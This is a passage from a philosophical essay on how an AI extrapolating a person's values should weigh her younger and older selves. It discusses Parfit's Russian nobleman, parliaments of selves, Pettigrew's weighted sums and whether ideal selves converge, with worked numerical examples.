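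We could ask instead which procedure she would endorse once idealised, but we would already need a procedure for idealising her. A procedure also isn't justified just because the person it produces endorses it. If someone brainwashed her into maximising paperclips, she might well say afterwards that the brainwashing had shown her the truth. Carlsmith's less extreme example is a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who knows that the novel would convert her has to decide whether her idealisation should include reading it. She can refuse, but she can't use extrapolation to check whether she was right to refuse, because the result depends on whether the extrapolation includes the novel.

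Carlsmith still gives the present self a large role. He regards the attitudes of his hypothetical selves as facts about what he would think under various conditions, and holds that he must choose how far to defer to them. He imagines ghostly copies of himself who have unlimited time and set up a civilisation to explore what is worth valuing. He would be strongly inclined to trust them early on, and less so as they became incomprehensible to him. On this account, the present matters because that is when people choose. It does not follow that one day's choice should govern all later days, and an AI that treated it as final would stop people from choosing in the way Carlsmith has in mind.

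A reader commenting on Carlsmith's post suggests a more cautious way to rely on the present self. The person could approve one small improvement, such as removing the risk of extinction, and let her slightly improved self approve the next, rather than approve a whole procedure in advance. The reader concedes that this helps little once she has fixed the most urgent and obvious problems, and that even the early steps can change the balance between her conflicting desires.

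### The Russian nobleman

An AI that serves only E(25) makes the younger self an authority over the older one. *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who tries to arrange something similar. He will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think that he has ceased to exist. In middle age he does lose them, and he asks for her consent to revoke the document.

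Parfit contrasts this with asking a friend never to give you cigarettes, even if you beg for them. The friend can ignore your begging because addiction clouds your judgment, as extreme pain would. Odysseus's crew could ignore his pleas from the mast for the same reason. But nothing clouds the middle-aged Russian's judgment, and most people think someone of sound mind can always release others from promises made to him. The Russian's wife can therefore consider herself bound only if, in some sense, the man trying to release her is not the man she promised.

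Parfit thinks there is such a sense. On the view he favours, a person's identity over time consists in connections such as memories, intentions and traits of character. These can be stronger or weaker, like the connections between medieval and modern England. After a great enough change, we can speak of a later self. The wife may feel that doing what her husband's later self wants would betray the young man she married. Parfit claims only that his view makes her attitude more plausible.

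An AI extrapolated from the young man might act as the wife does, with much more power. We may admire her only because we side with the peasants, in which case our admiration doesn't show that earlier selves can have authority over later ones. Suppose that a young aristocrat despises the peasants and fears that age will make him soft, so he has his wife promise never to let him give them any land. Years later, he begs her to release him. If we now side with the older man, our reaction to Parfit's case is better evidence of our politics than of which self should decide.

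Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, argues that Parfit's own principles undermine the arrangement. If the older man is a different self, he cannot release the wife from a promise she made to the younger one. But by the same reasoning, one self cannot commit another, so the young man had no right to sign away land that only his later self would inherit. Beck adds that the older man has lost his socialism but kept some of his memories, projects and character traits, so he still has some right to release her. The wife has presumably also changed over twenty years, and may no longer be the self who promised.

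Beck's argument is a problem for any permanent starting time. If the woman at 25 and the woman at 65 are one person, she can normally change her mind, so it is strange for an AI to hold her to what she thought forty years ago. If they are different selves, the younger one needs a right to run the older one's life, and it is not clear that coming first gives her one.

### Why this moment?

Muehlhauser and Williamson object that any choice of moment is ad hoc. This objection is especially awkward for an AI, because the starting time would be the day someone switched it on. Engineering delays, funding and competition between companies might determine that date, and none of these has anything to do with what is good for the woman. Yet a year's delay could mean that the AI extrapolates her volition after her husband's death instead of before it.

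The extrapolation would reduce this dependence. Suppose the AI extrapolates her volition while she is grieving and feels that nothing matters. Her ideal self would know that grief usually eases, and she may wish to be someone who can see past it. The result could then be much the same as it would have been a month earlier. Extrapolation may also remove the effects of a fever or a short depression in this way.

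Other events change people more deeply. A mother whose child dies of a rare disease may devote the rest of her life to a cause she had never thought about. She has learned something, but her new devotion doesn't just correct an error, and extrapolating her volition from before the death might lead to different ideals than extrapolating it from after. A brain injury could change what she cares about without teaching her anything.

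Yudkowsky accepts a good deal of chance in the outcome. He remarks that a bird chirping outside the window might affect the programmers' choices and, through them, humanity's destiny. He doesn't much mind which of several end points the process reaches, provided that people end up in a good place to live. This is reasonable if everyone affected would find each result acceptable. It is less comforting in the case of the three futures, because each future is the last choice of one of her selves.

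The arguments for extrapolating from the present moment apply equally to every later moment when it arrives. A person can truthfully say at 25, and again at 45, that her current perspective is the only one she can decide from. At most, this supports giving each self authority in her own time. An AI that extrapolates her volition once and acts on the result for decades gives one self permanent authority.

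The AI could instead redo the extrapolation each morning from her current mind. This would treat her selves more equally, but it would bring back the problem of the pill, since the AI could influence the person it would consult the next day. It might also serve her badly by the standards of all her selves. She could spend twenty years on exploration, drop it at 45 for a public cause, and turn to family and friends at 65, too late for much of what makes a life centered on them attractive.

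Yudkowsky does not always treat a person's present mind as good enough. He speculates that humanity might require a six-year-old to grow into an eighteen-year-old before deciding what to become. The reason is presumably that children are immature, but people keep maturing after eighteen. Anyone who would delay a child's extrapolation for this reason needs to explain why a 25-year-old's should not be delayed too.

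### When the present self listens to later ones

Someone who defends extrapolating from the present can reply that a person's ideal self today may want the wishes of her later selves to count. Someone who chooses a pension at 25 usually wants it to suit her at 65, even if she cannot predict what her tastes will be. In his comment on Muehlhauser and Williamson's *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky says his current values include values about having new desires fulfilled.

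Under Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, the AI should also change course now if people would predictably be horrified later by what it is doing. He asks whether the past should have a veto over the future, and notes that even most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A woman who applies this lesson to herself at 25 will not want her present views to bind her for life.

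The reply works when her ideal selves accept the same arrangement. Suppose that at 25, 45 and 65 they would all say she should live by her own considered view at every age, unless someone has drugged or deceived her into it. The AI would then receive the same instruction whichever of those ages she was at launch. The exception for drugs and deception would also stop the AI from using either to give her later views that are easier to satisfy.

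It is not enough for each self to care what the others think, because each may listen on her own terms. Suppose that the scores given earlier for the three futures are comparable after all, and that each self counts her own scores for a half and those of the other two for a quarter each. The totals then depend on which self the AI starts from:

| Starting age | X: exploration | Y: public cause | Z: family and quiet |
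|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 25 | 6 | 5.5 | 3.75 |
| 45 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 5 |
| 65 | 4.5 | 4 | 6.25 |

Each of the three selves gives the other two a combined half of the weight, yet each still gets her own favourite when the extrapolation starts from her. The launch date therefore still decides the outcome, as it did when the selves ignored one another. To avoid this, they would have to agree on the weights, and reaching that agreement is a problem for anyone who wants to combine the selves.

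The reply may fail completely for the young nobleman. He foresees that his ideals may fade, and he wants his wife, or the AI, to ignore the man he will become. Parfit describes only his actual wishes, so an extrapolated version of him might relent, perhaps after learning more about how people come to change their politics. But he already knows that he may change, which is why he took precautions. If his extrapolated self still refuses, the designers could tell the AI to listen to the older man anyway. The young man's extrapolated volition would then no longer decide whose wishes count, and the designers would need another reason to count the older man's.

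## Second answer: combine the selves by voting, bargaining or weighting

If the AI consulted all of a person's selves from the start, designers could count the older man's wishes without asking the younger man's permission. The AI would extrapolate the woman's volition separately from ages 25, 45 and 65, then combine the three results into one instruction. No self would rule the others, and the launch date would matter less. But the AI would need a rule for combining the results.

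### A parliament of selves

The best-known rule comes from work on moral uncertainty, the problem of how to act when you don't know which moral theory is true. In 2009 Nick Bostrom described a model he was developing with Toby Ord, in which each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to your confidence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and you do what they decide. Suppose you are 90% confident in egoism and 10% confident in utilitarianism, the view that you should maximise everyone's total happiness. The egoists will mostly get their way, but the utilitarians can trade their votes on small matters for support on the ones they care about most. You might then live selfishly except for donating part of your income to research on preventing human extinction.

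To keep a bare majority from holding all the power, Bostrom has the delegates bargain in the belief that an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, although the option with the most votes always wins. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, illustrate the effect with Kira, who is choosing dinner. She has 40% confidence in the view that only human welfare matters, which favours pork pie. She has 30% in a view that counts pigs but not clams, 20% in a ban on pork, and 10% in a view that counts all animals. If Kira follows her favourite theory, she orders the pie. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she orders linguine with clams. Newberry and Ord expect her parliament to settle on lentil curry, which many delegates would not rank first but none would strongly oppose.

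Muehlhauser and Williamson replaced the theories with selves. In their version, the AI simulates a person extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths of development, appoints some of these selves to a parliament, and lets them vote and trade. They argued that this avoids the too-many-voices objection because it supplies the missing rule. They doubted that it could define a person's good, but said they would feel better informed about their own values if they knew how such a parliament had voted. Yudkowsky called the parliament the best model yet offered, and thought that only the available hardware limits the number of voices.

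More computing power would help if three selves were a poor sample of a person's life. An AI that modelled her at every age might find that the outlook she had at 25 lasted only six months. But if she held each of three conflicting outlooks for a long time, modelling thousands of her selves would still leave the AI with three conflicting outlooks to combine.

Replacing theories with selves also removes the basis for allocating seats. A theory gets 30% of the seats because you are 30% confident that it is true, but a self, such as the woman at 45, can't be true or false. If there were an independent fact about what is good for her, each self's seats could reflect the chance that this self is right about it. Without such a fact, the designers have to decide how much each self deserves to count.

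### The three selves vote

Suppose each self gets one vote. At 25 she scored exploration (X) at 10, the public cause (Y) at 6 and the quiet family life (Z) at 0. Her scores for X, Y and Z were 0, 10 and 5 at 45, and 4, 0 and 10 at 65. X beats Y with the votes of the selves at 25 and 65, Y beats Z with those at 25 and 45, and Z beats X with those at 45 and 65, so each option loses to one of the others.

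The AI could hold two votes in a row, but the order would then decide the outcome. If X meets Y first, X wins and then loses to Z. If Y meets Z first, X wins overall, and if Z meets X first, Y does. Newberry and Ord find the same cycle among three moral theories and count it as a major defect of the parliament. Bundling many decisions together reduces the problem, since delegates can then give way on those that matter little to them. This would help the woman's selves divide up holidays and savings, but it helps less here because each option is already a whole life.

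Bargaining does not break the deadlock either. If each self votes for her favourite and the delegates expect a lottery, each future has a one-in-three chance. The selves at 25, 45 and 65 then have expected scores of about 5.3, 5 and 4.7 points. No trade of votes among the three futures would benefit everyone who had to agree to it. For example, if the self at 25 switched her vote to Y, her expected score would fall from 5.3 to 4. The actual count would be a three-way tie, which one extra delegate for any of the selves would break.

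An actual lottery would at least treat the selves alike, and nobody would have to compare a score of 10 given at age 25 with a 10 given at 65. But the selves are nearly equal only until the draw, after which one has her favourite future and another has her least favourite. The AI must still decide how many tickets to give each self.

The parliament does better when a compromise is available. Suppose the AI finds a fourth future, W, with some travel, some public work and an unhurried old age, and the selves score it 5.5, 5.2 and 4.8. All three prefer W to the lottery, so they have reason to agree on it. The rules would have to make the agreement binding, because each self would gain by going back to her favourite while the other two kept to the agreement.

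The AI could divide some things among the woman's selves, such as money for their projects. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, discuss splitting charitable donations in a similar way, in proportion to one's confidence in the theories that recommend each charity, and note that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars roughly like this. A vocation, or a decision about having children, is harder to divide.

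### Adding up the scores

Voting ignores how much each self cares. Adding the scores accounts for this, provided they measure the same thing in every row. Within a row, gambles give the scores a definite meaning, by a standard method that Pettigrew (2018) describes in *Choosing for Changing Selves*. If the woman at 25 scores X at 10, Z at 0 and Y at 6, she finds Y exactly as good as a gamble with a 60% chance of X and a 40% chance of Z. Likewise, her self at 65 scores X at 4 because she finds it exactly as good as a gamble with a 40% chance of Z and a 60% chance of Y.

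This method leaves the end points open. One could run her scores at 65 from 0 to 20, or from 100 to 110, and every gamble would come out the same. MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*, gives the general rule for moral theories of this kind: if a function u represents a theory's rankings and the ratios between its differences, so does au + b, for any positive a and any b. Adding or subtracting a constant from a whole row does not affect which of the three futures has the highest total, but multiplying it can:

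| Scores added | X: exploration | Y: public cause | Z: family and quiet | Winner |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| As given | 14 | 16 | 15 | Y |
| Self at 65 doubled | 18 | 16 | 25 | Z |
| Self at 25 doubled | 24 | 22 | 15 | X |

Much smaller changes would be enough. Stretching the scores at 65 by more than 10% makes Z win, and stretching those at 25 by more than 50% makes X win. The AI cannot tell from her choices among gambles at each age whether to stretch the scores.

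Muehlhauser and Williamson cite Gibbard's 1989 work on this problem of comparison within one life. The woman at 65 may remember her passion at 25 as sillier, or grander, than it felt, so her memory may not make the comparison easier than one between two people. Hammond's *Interpersonal comparisons of utility* (2012) opens by quoting an admission that comparisons between people are more like judgements of value than of verifiable fact. If comparisons between ages are similar, the AI cannot find the right multiplier by studying her more closely.

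### What Harsanyi's theorem settles

A theorem John Harsanyi proved in 1955 seems to favour adding. Suppose each self's preferences about futures and gambles, and the AI's preferences on the woman's behalf, obey the usual axioms of expected utility. Suppose also that the AI is indifferent between two options whenever all the selves are, and prefers one whenever they all do. Then the AI must rank options by a weighted sum of the selves' scores.

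The theorem does not determine the weights. An AI that gave all the weight to the self at 25 would satisfy every condition, so extrapolating from a single moment is a special case of the sum. The theorem also does not show that the conditions are right for this task. A weighted sum can never rank a lottery above every future in it, so someone who prefers the equal lottery because it is fairer to the selves must reject one of the axioms. Under equal weights, the compromise W also totals only 15.5, less than Y's 16, even though Y gives nothing to the self at 65.

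*A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV*, an anonymous 2013 post, argued that Kenneth Arrow's theorem threatened the whole project. Arrow had shown that no rule for combining people's rankings can meet four modest fairness conditions and always produce a ranking without cycles. The post added that using strengths of preference does not avoid the problem, because Ehud Kalai and David Schmeidler extended the result to them in 1977. Commenters replied that Harsanyi's theorem was more relevant, and that the extension assumes we know people's preference scores only up to the choice of scale and zero point. If the scores were on a common scale, one could add them together.

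Yudkowsky, who joined that discussion, called the choice of scaling factor the big issue. He was wary of using the theorems as moral guides, and suggested imagining an auction in which everyone has the same amount of money to spend on the outcome. This would prevent anyone from becoming a *utility monster*, whose enormous preferences outweigh everybody else's. Giving each of the woman's selves an equal budget would be another way to set their weights.

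One can also combine rankings without using strengths of preference. In *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, Adler (2016) studied how to combine the moral rankings of a community of ideal advisors. If the advisors may disagree in any way, only a unanimity rule meets his conditions, and that rule would not rank any of the woman's three futures above another.

### Putting the selves on one scale

A simple way to get a common scale is to give every self's worst option 0 and her best option the same top score. The woman's table already follows this *zero-one rule*, with 10 in place of 1. Pettigrew rejects the rule because of cases like Michael, who keeps imagining more horrible ways for life to go. Each new horror takes the score of 0, which raises Michael's score for a lemon ice cream even though he likes it no better than before.

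The same thing can happen with the three futures. Suppose the AI adds a future V to the list. At 25 and 65 the woman scores it 5, but at 45 she finds it as far below X as X is below Y. To fit V in at 0, the rule changes her scores at 45 to 5 for X, 10 for Y and 7.5 for Z. The totals are now 19 for X, 16 for Y, 17.5 for Z and 10 for V. Adding V makes X win instead of Y, even though V comes last, and the self at 45 gets her least favourite of the original three futures.

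*Variance normalisation* uses all of a self's scores, not just the highest and lowest. It rescales each row so that all rows have the same variance, the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. Newberry and Ord report that Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues considered this the most promising way to give moral theories an equal say. They also warn that normalising can make the choice depend on irrelevant alternatives. With the woman's original scores, the method selects Y, but when V is added it selects X, as the zero-one rule does.

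If someone doubles all the scores at 65 before the AI normalises them, the doubling cancels out and the result stays the same. This prevents a self from gaining influence by exaggerating, but it also removes any real difference in strength. If exploration was a strong need at 25 and family life is a mild preference at 65, the method treats them as equally strong. Someone who thinks no such difference exists can accept this, but they would be defending equal influence as fair and couldn't claim to have measured how much each self cares.

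Pettigrew thinks that strengths of desire are real and that people can compare them across time. We recognise a strong desire by its effects, such as how disappointed someone is when it goes unmet and what they will risk for it. In his method, a person matches one difference in value with another. Suppose the woman at 65 judges that she values family life more than she did at 25, by as much as the gap she then saw between exploration and the public cause (4 points), and values the public cause less, by as much as the gap she then saw between it and family life (6 points). On the scale she used at 25, she now gives Z a score of 4 and Y a score of 0. Her row at 65 shrinks from 4, 0 and 10 to 1.6, 0 and 4. If her scores at 45 need no adjustment, Y wins easily.

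This method is better than the zero-one rule because imagining new horrors does not change the matches. But it depends on her judging correctly how much she used to care, and her self at 25 might make different matches. An AI that could examine both minds might do better than she can. Even then, the comparison would not settle whether feeling things more intensely at 25 should give that self more say over her whole life.

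### Pettigrew's weighted sum

Pettigrew wrote his book after years of struggling with the decision whether to adopt a child. He expected that parenthood might change what he valued, and asked which values he should use to decide. His answer treats a person's past, present and future selves as a group on whose behalf the present self chooses. The value of an act *a* is

V(a) = Σₛ P(s) Σᵢ αₛ,ᵢ Uₛ,ᵢ(s).

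Here s is a way the world might go, P(s) is how likely the person now thinks s is if they choose *a*, and Uₛ,ᵢ(s) is how much their self at time i in that world values s. The weights α sum to 1 within each world. The person uses only their present beliefs about what will happen, but takes a weighted average of the values of all their selves.

He applies this to Aneri, who must choose between becoming a police officer and a conservation officer. She now scores the police job 3 and the conservation job 5. Joining the police would make her value conformity more, and she would then score the police job 10. In conservation her values would stay as they are. If she ignores her past selves and gives her present self a weight of α and her future self 1 − α, the police job is worth 3α + 10(1 − α), and conservation is worth 5. She should join the police if α is below 5/7 and go into conservation if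 it is above.

Pettigrew argues for averaging on the grounds that a compromise should be no further from the selves than it needs to be. If three friends rate an evening of darts 6, 9 and 3, it would be perverse to give it a group rating of 1, because 4 is closer to all three ratings. With a suitable measure of distance, any set of group ratings that isn't a weighted average of the individual ones can be replaced by a set that is closer to everyone's. This supports averages over many other rules, but every weighted average passes the test, including one that gives a single self all the weight.

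He finds few rational constraints on the weights but offers considerations for choosing them. The main one is *connectedness*: a person may give more weight to selves who share more of their present memories, beliefs and values. This makes sense for someone making her own decision, who might otherwise feel alienated from it. For an AI, it makes the result depend on the launch date again. An AI launched when the woman is 25 will favour her younger selves, and one launched when she is 65 will favour her older ones. The earlier half-and-quarters weighting, for a self who listens to the others, was of this kind, and it produced a different favourite for each starting age.

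Burri's *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* (2022) makes a related complaint. In one example, Fernando can commit a tenth of his pension to charity, but knows that once retired he would rather spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. The formula can recommend either choice, depending on the weights. If connectedness gives his present self more weight, it favours the charity. In a second example, Fernanda wants the portraits now and will prefer the charity later, so the same reasoning favours the portraits. Burri thinks it reasonable to give Fernanda's later self more weight because its values are morally better. The theory can accommodate this, but only if someone first judges which self has the better values and sets the weights to match.

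The result can also depend on how finely the outcomes are described. Pettigrew illustrates this with a child, Sophie. If he adopts her, his values will change as he learns whether she is an introvert or an extrovert. When he describes the outcome only as becoming her parent, every self scores it 2, against 1 for not adopting. When he distinguishes the two temperaments and weights his selves equally, adoption scores 0 and loses. This is because some of his later selves will believe that she has one temperament and strongly dislike the thought of the other, which may be the one she has. Pettigrew's remedy is to describe outcomes finely enough to include everything that any of the selves will ever care about. An AI might do this better than a person, but it would first have to know which selves to include.

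### Who gets a seat?

Suppose the AI appoints one self for each year of the woman's life from 20 to 80. She has the outlook of the 25-year-old until 34, that of the 45-year-old from 35 to 54, and that of the 65-year-old afterwards. These outlooks have 15, 20 and 26 seats, and Z wins both the vote and the sum of scores. If she were going to die at 60, the last group would have only 6 seats and Y would win both. So what the AI should do for her at 25 would depend on how long she will live, which is partly up to the AI, and the life of exploration carries some risk of an early death. If the AI extended her life by centuries, selves she can hardly imagine would outnumber the rest.

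If each age is to count equally, past selves need a vote too. Pettigrew disagrees with the many philosophers who think a person may ignore what they used to want. In his example, Blandine gave up time with her friends for years to practise music and study, so that she could support herself as a musician. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music, and she now wants to study physics. Pettigrew thinks she may reasonably give some weight to the earlier selves whose sacrifices won her a university place. On this view, a past self's claim depends on what it gave up, so giving every year an equal vote would be too simple.

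Different paths of development add more candidates. The woman at 65 after a life of exploration may differ from the woman at 65 after raising a family, and each may prefer the life she has had. If the AI admits all the selves she could become, most of the parliament will consist of people who never exist. Muehlhauser and Williamson pointed out that if most of the lives open to someone would drive them insane, delegates chosen at random could be mostly insane too. They also worried that we might have moral responsibilities to accurate simulations themselves, which would limit the number of delegates regardless of the hardware available.

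Deciding which selves to exclude as insane is hard. Nobody would include a self who suffers from constant delusions, but the woman at 25 might regard her comfortable 65-year-old self as corrupted, and the 65-year-old might regard her younger self as a fanatic. If either could set the standard for inclusion, she could win by disqualifying the other.

Pettigrew's formula avoids crowding by counting, for each possible future, only the selves who exist in it. Aneri's future self in the police raises the score of the police job, but her score of 1 for conservation does not count, so the choice determines whose scores are used to make it. If an AI could make Aneri love police work so much that her future self would score it 100, the police job would win even if her present self had 97% of the weight. Fixing the weights in advance therefore does not prevent the problem of the pill.

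If the AI instead gives every possible self a vote, some will be voting on whether they ever exist. The 65-year-old with grandchildren may vote for Z because she wants to be real, or because she can't bear the thought of a world without them. Pettigrew's case of Deborah shows how misleading such votes can be. Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty, but the danger will pass in three months. If she conceives now, she will love that child and probably be glad she didn't wait. Her gladness would be sincere, but it seems a poor reason not to wait. Cheragh, by contrast, will regret whichever choice she makes. If she writes her novel, her literary standards will rise and she will wish she hadn't written it, but if she doesn't write it, she will wish she had.

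### Who sets the weights?

Aggregation answers one part of Sobel's objection, that ideal advisor theories have no rule for choosing between conflicting selves. Several rules now exist, and each can produce a verdict. Some verdicts don't depend much on the details. If the AI found a future that every self scored 8, it would beat X, Y and Z under any weighting that gave each self less than half the weight. For people whose selves can find compromises that good, the parliament is a useful method, and small errors in the weights would not change the result.

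For the three futures as they stand, the result depends almost entirely on the weights. Someone who prefers exploration can choose a scale on which it wins, and someone who prefers the family life can choose one on which that wins. Sobel could then repeat his question and ask what makes these weights the right ones for her. Even equal weights, which may look neutral, require designers to say whether they mean equal weight for each self, each year or each outlook, and on what scale.

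If the selves choose the weights by voting, they first need to know how many votes each of them has, and each has reason to favour weights that lead to her preferred life. An earlier vote to settle that number would face the same difficulty. The regress stops only if the selves already agree on how much each of them should count.

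## Third answer: the ideal selves agree

If a person's ideal selves all wanted the same thing, an AI would not need to decide how much weight to give each one, because any vote or weighted sum would give the same result. The launch date would not matter either. Defenders of this answer accept that people change, but they claim that the differences between someone's younger and older selves come from ignorance or poor reasoning, and would disappear if each self learned enough and thought for long enough.

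This doesn't help the woman with the three futures, because her ideal selves already know the relevant facts and still disagree. A defender has to show that real people rarely or never have scores like hers.

Philosophers have mostly debated a more ambitious claim, that the ideal selves of *different* people would agree. If that is true, one person's ideal selves at 25 and at 65 would also agree. But a person's ideal selves could agree with each other throughout her life and with hardly anyone else's, so an argument that doesn't establish agreement across humanity may still establish it within one life.

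### Smith's fully rational agents

The philosopher Michael Smith defended the ambitious claim in his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*. He held that people have reason to do what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational. A fully rational person, in his sense, has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly. Correct deliberation includes working out the means to one's ends and imagining the options vividly, but Smith thought its most important part was making one's desires more coherent and unified. *Converging on values* (Hubin 1999) describes a case that fits Smith's view well. Two people want their friends to flourish but have no such wish for strangers. They look for a relevant difference between friends and strangers, find none they are willing to rely on, and come to want everyone to flourish.

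Smith claimed that everyone who deliberated this way would end up with the same desires about what to do in any given situation. Dalsotto (2018) notes in *Is convergence in desires possible?* that Smith took moral reasons to apply to other people and to our own possible and future selves. The woman's ideal selves at 25 and 65 should therefore want the same thing for her in the same situation.

Smith thought that the desires a person starts with are arbitrary, and that something arbitrary cannot justify an action. He concluded that there can be reasons for action only if rational people would reach the same desires whatever desires they started with. He also argued from history that moral argument tends to produce agreement, and he thought the best explanation was that people were converging on moral truths that are far from obvious. People already share words such as "courage" and "brutality",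 which would hardly be possible if they agreed about nothing. Some disputes that once looked hopeless have ended, partly through argument, and some current ones persist for lack of free debate.

Smith does not expect rational people to like the same drinks, because he treats such a preference as part of a person's circumstances. He prefers beer to wine, but he can agree with a wine drinker that a good wine bar nearby would give him a reason to go there if he preferred wine. The woman's ideal selves could treat her changing taste for loud concerts the same way.

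Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, praised this treatment of tastes but pointed out that Smith needed much more. Some people want to dress fashionably even in a future when they no longer care how they look, while others treat fashion as a mere taste. Fully rational people would have to agree on which preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and then share the ideals. These include what Allan Gibbard calls *existential* ideals, where someone chooses what kind of person to be without thinking that reason requires the choice. Smith's procedure would have to remove such ideals or lead their holders to see that reason does require them.

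The woman's contempt for comfort at 25 could be an existential ideal. She refuses to become a comfortable person, but she need not think that such people are irrational or misinformed. It is hard to see which fact or logical rule would correct her.

Sobel also distinguishes thick from thin convergence. Two people may both want to hear a particular Rolling Stones album at high volume, or they may agree only in wanting some music. The first agreement is thicker because it specifies what they want in more detail. Very thin agreement is easy to find, since perhaps every rational agent wants to live a good life. The woman's three selves could agree on that while each thought a different future was the good life. Sobel worries that a defender of convergence could answer every apparent disagreement by moving to a thinner description. An AI that has to choose between exploration, the public cause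 and the family life can't use a description that fits all three.

The selves could even share a complete theory of reasons and still want different futures. Suppose they all accept that a person at a given age has reason to do what her informed desires at that age favour, and they all work out correctly what those desires are. They then agree about what she has reason to do at 25 and at 65, but each still wants the AI to bring about the future she herself prefers.

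### Does past agreement support future agreement?

Sobel is not persuaded by the history either. He says many of the arguments that produced moral agreement contained factual or logical mistakes. Often the audience was in no position to object, or already shared the speaker's upbringing and moral vocabulary, and often the speaker was persuasive for reasons unrelated to the quality of the argument. To support his claim, Smith would need a series of cases in which people from radically different cultures came to agree because the facts and reasoning were good. Sobel adds that much past agreement relied on religious authority. He quotes Parfit's 1984 remark that non-religious ethics is at a very early stage, and that nobody can yet predict whether it will reach agreement as mathematics does.

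Some of this matters less within a single life. The woman at 25 and the woman at 65 share a language, an upbringing and many memories. Agreement among people with a shared background is poor evidence for Smith's claim, because he needs all possible rational beings to agree, however different they are at the start. Someone who claims only that each person's own ideal selves agree with one another can use that evidence, because those selves share a background too.

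But the problem of people who can't object is worse within a single life. At 65 the woman may say that she has thought through her old contempt for comfort and found it was mostly vanity. Her 25-year-old self can't reply that she has simply got tired. People regularly report that they have grown wiser, and they may be right, but their earlier selves can't dispute it. A fairer test would give both selves the same information and let each answer the other.

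Smith's 1994 theory made convergence a condition of there being any reasons at all. If convergence fails, nobody has a reason to avoid pain, or to choose an ice cream they like over one they find disgusting. Sobel could not take this consequence seriously. He saw nothing wrong with the idea that his liking for chocolate gives him a reason to choose it, whatever other rational agents prefer. An AI designer can take the same view, and ask how far a person's ideal selves agree without treating all the person's wishes as worthless if those selves disagree.

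### Differences that grow under reflection

Hubin, replying to Smith, accepts that deliberation can change even what people want for its own sake, by correcting their beliefs. Someone who loves dangerous sports may learn how much they frighten his family, and try to lose the desire because he cares more about not frightening them. The woman at 25 might give up some of her wish to explore for a similar reason. But this works only because the person already has another desire that the new information bears on. Hubin doubts that any amount of information and orderly thinking would produce agreement between someone who wants others to flourish and someone who wants them to suffer as an end in itself.

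Reflection could also push people apart. Hubin imagines two people, one of whom wants a slightly more progressive income tax than the other. As they learn more and make their views more systematic, one becomes a radical egalitarian and the other a supporter of laissez-faire. The same could happen to one person at two ages. She might value freedom slightly more than loyalty at 25 and slightly less at 65. If each self builds an outlook around the value she puts first, their ideal selves may disagree more than the actual ones do.

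His third point concerns a single starting time. He calls one set of desires an *admissible successor* of another if a person could reach it from the other by correcting beliefs and deliberating properly, without making any rational error. He argues that some sets of desires very likely have more than one admissible successor, because the same particular desires can be unified in different ways, just as many theories fit the same observations. If so, the woman's desires at 25 could lead to two different ideal selves, and arbitrary features of her psychology would determine which she became. In Yudkowsky's terms, her volition would have spread. Her ideal selves from different ages then couldn't all agree, because even those from age 25 wouldn't.

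William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give a simple picture of how this could happen in *Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. They ask whether people in the future would come to agree on what makes the future good and be motivated to pursue it. People today have done very little moral reflection, they argue, so the current closeness of their views may not tell us much. Two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions will be near each other after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. In a footnote, they model reflection as a random walk on a plane. If two views start at the same point and move independently, the expected distance between them grows with the square root of the time spent reflecting.

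Extending the model to views that start a distance d apart gives a later average squared distance of d² + w, where w grows in proportion to time. Suppose the woman's selves at 25 and 65 start 1 unit apart, and two strangers start 10 units apart. By the time w has reached 900, the selves are typically about 30 units apart and the strangers about 32, so starting closer together makes little difference by then.

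For one person, however, the two walks would probably not be independent. Her ideal selves have much the same habits of thought, and the same argument may move both in the same direction. If this reduced w by nine tenths, to 90, they would end up only about 9.5 units apart. Agreement within a life would then be much easier to defend than agreement between strangers, mainly because the selves respond alike to what they learn and only slightly because they start out similar. The random walk also leaves out the possibility that both selves are drawn towards the same place.

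Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, accepts that his 1994 argument failed and explains why with two imaginary philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, named after Singer and Scanlon. Both are excellent reasoners who have considered each other's premises and rejected them for reasons they think are good. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, while Shcanlon bases morality on principles that people could justify to one another. We can't say which of them is the ideal reasoner without knowing whose premises deserve belief. Smith could not settle this by appealing to the values on which ideal reasoners agree, because he was trying to prove that they agree. In 1994 he had tried to exclude reasoners guilty of group-think or intellectual arrogance, but he found no way to define those faults without assuming which conclusions were right.

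Shinger could grow old and become Shcanlon. At 65 she would remember her utilitarian premises and think she had realized they were mistaken. A fully informed version of her at 25 would know the premises she would hold at 65 and might reject them just as confidently. The two have the same brain and life story, but we can't say which is ideal without first taking a side.

### Facts about value

Ideal selves might agree because they would all be discovering the same facts, as careful surveyors do when they measure the height of a hill. *Value realists* hold that some things matter whatever anyone wants. On this view, anyone who thinks well enough should eventually discover what those things are. In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit predicted that people would have similar beliefs about what matters if they all knew all the relevant facts other than facts about value, used the same concepts, reflected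 carefully on the arguments, and were free of distorting influences. He called this the Convergence Claim. He thought his own view depended on it, because deep disagreement under these conditions would be a reason to doubt that people can recognise truths about value at all.

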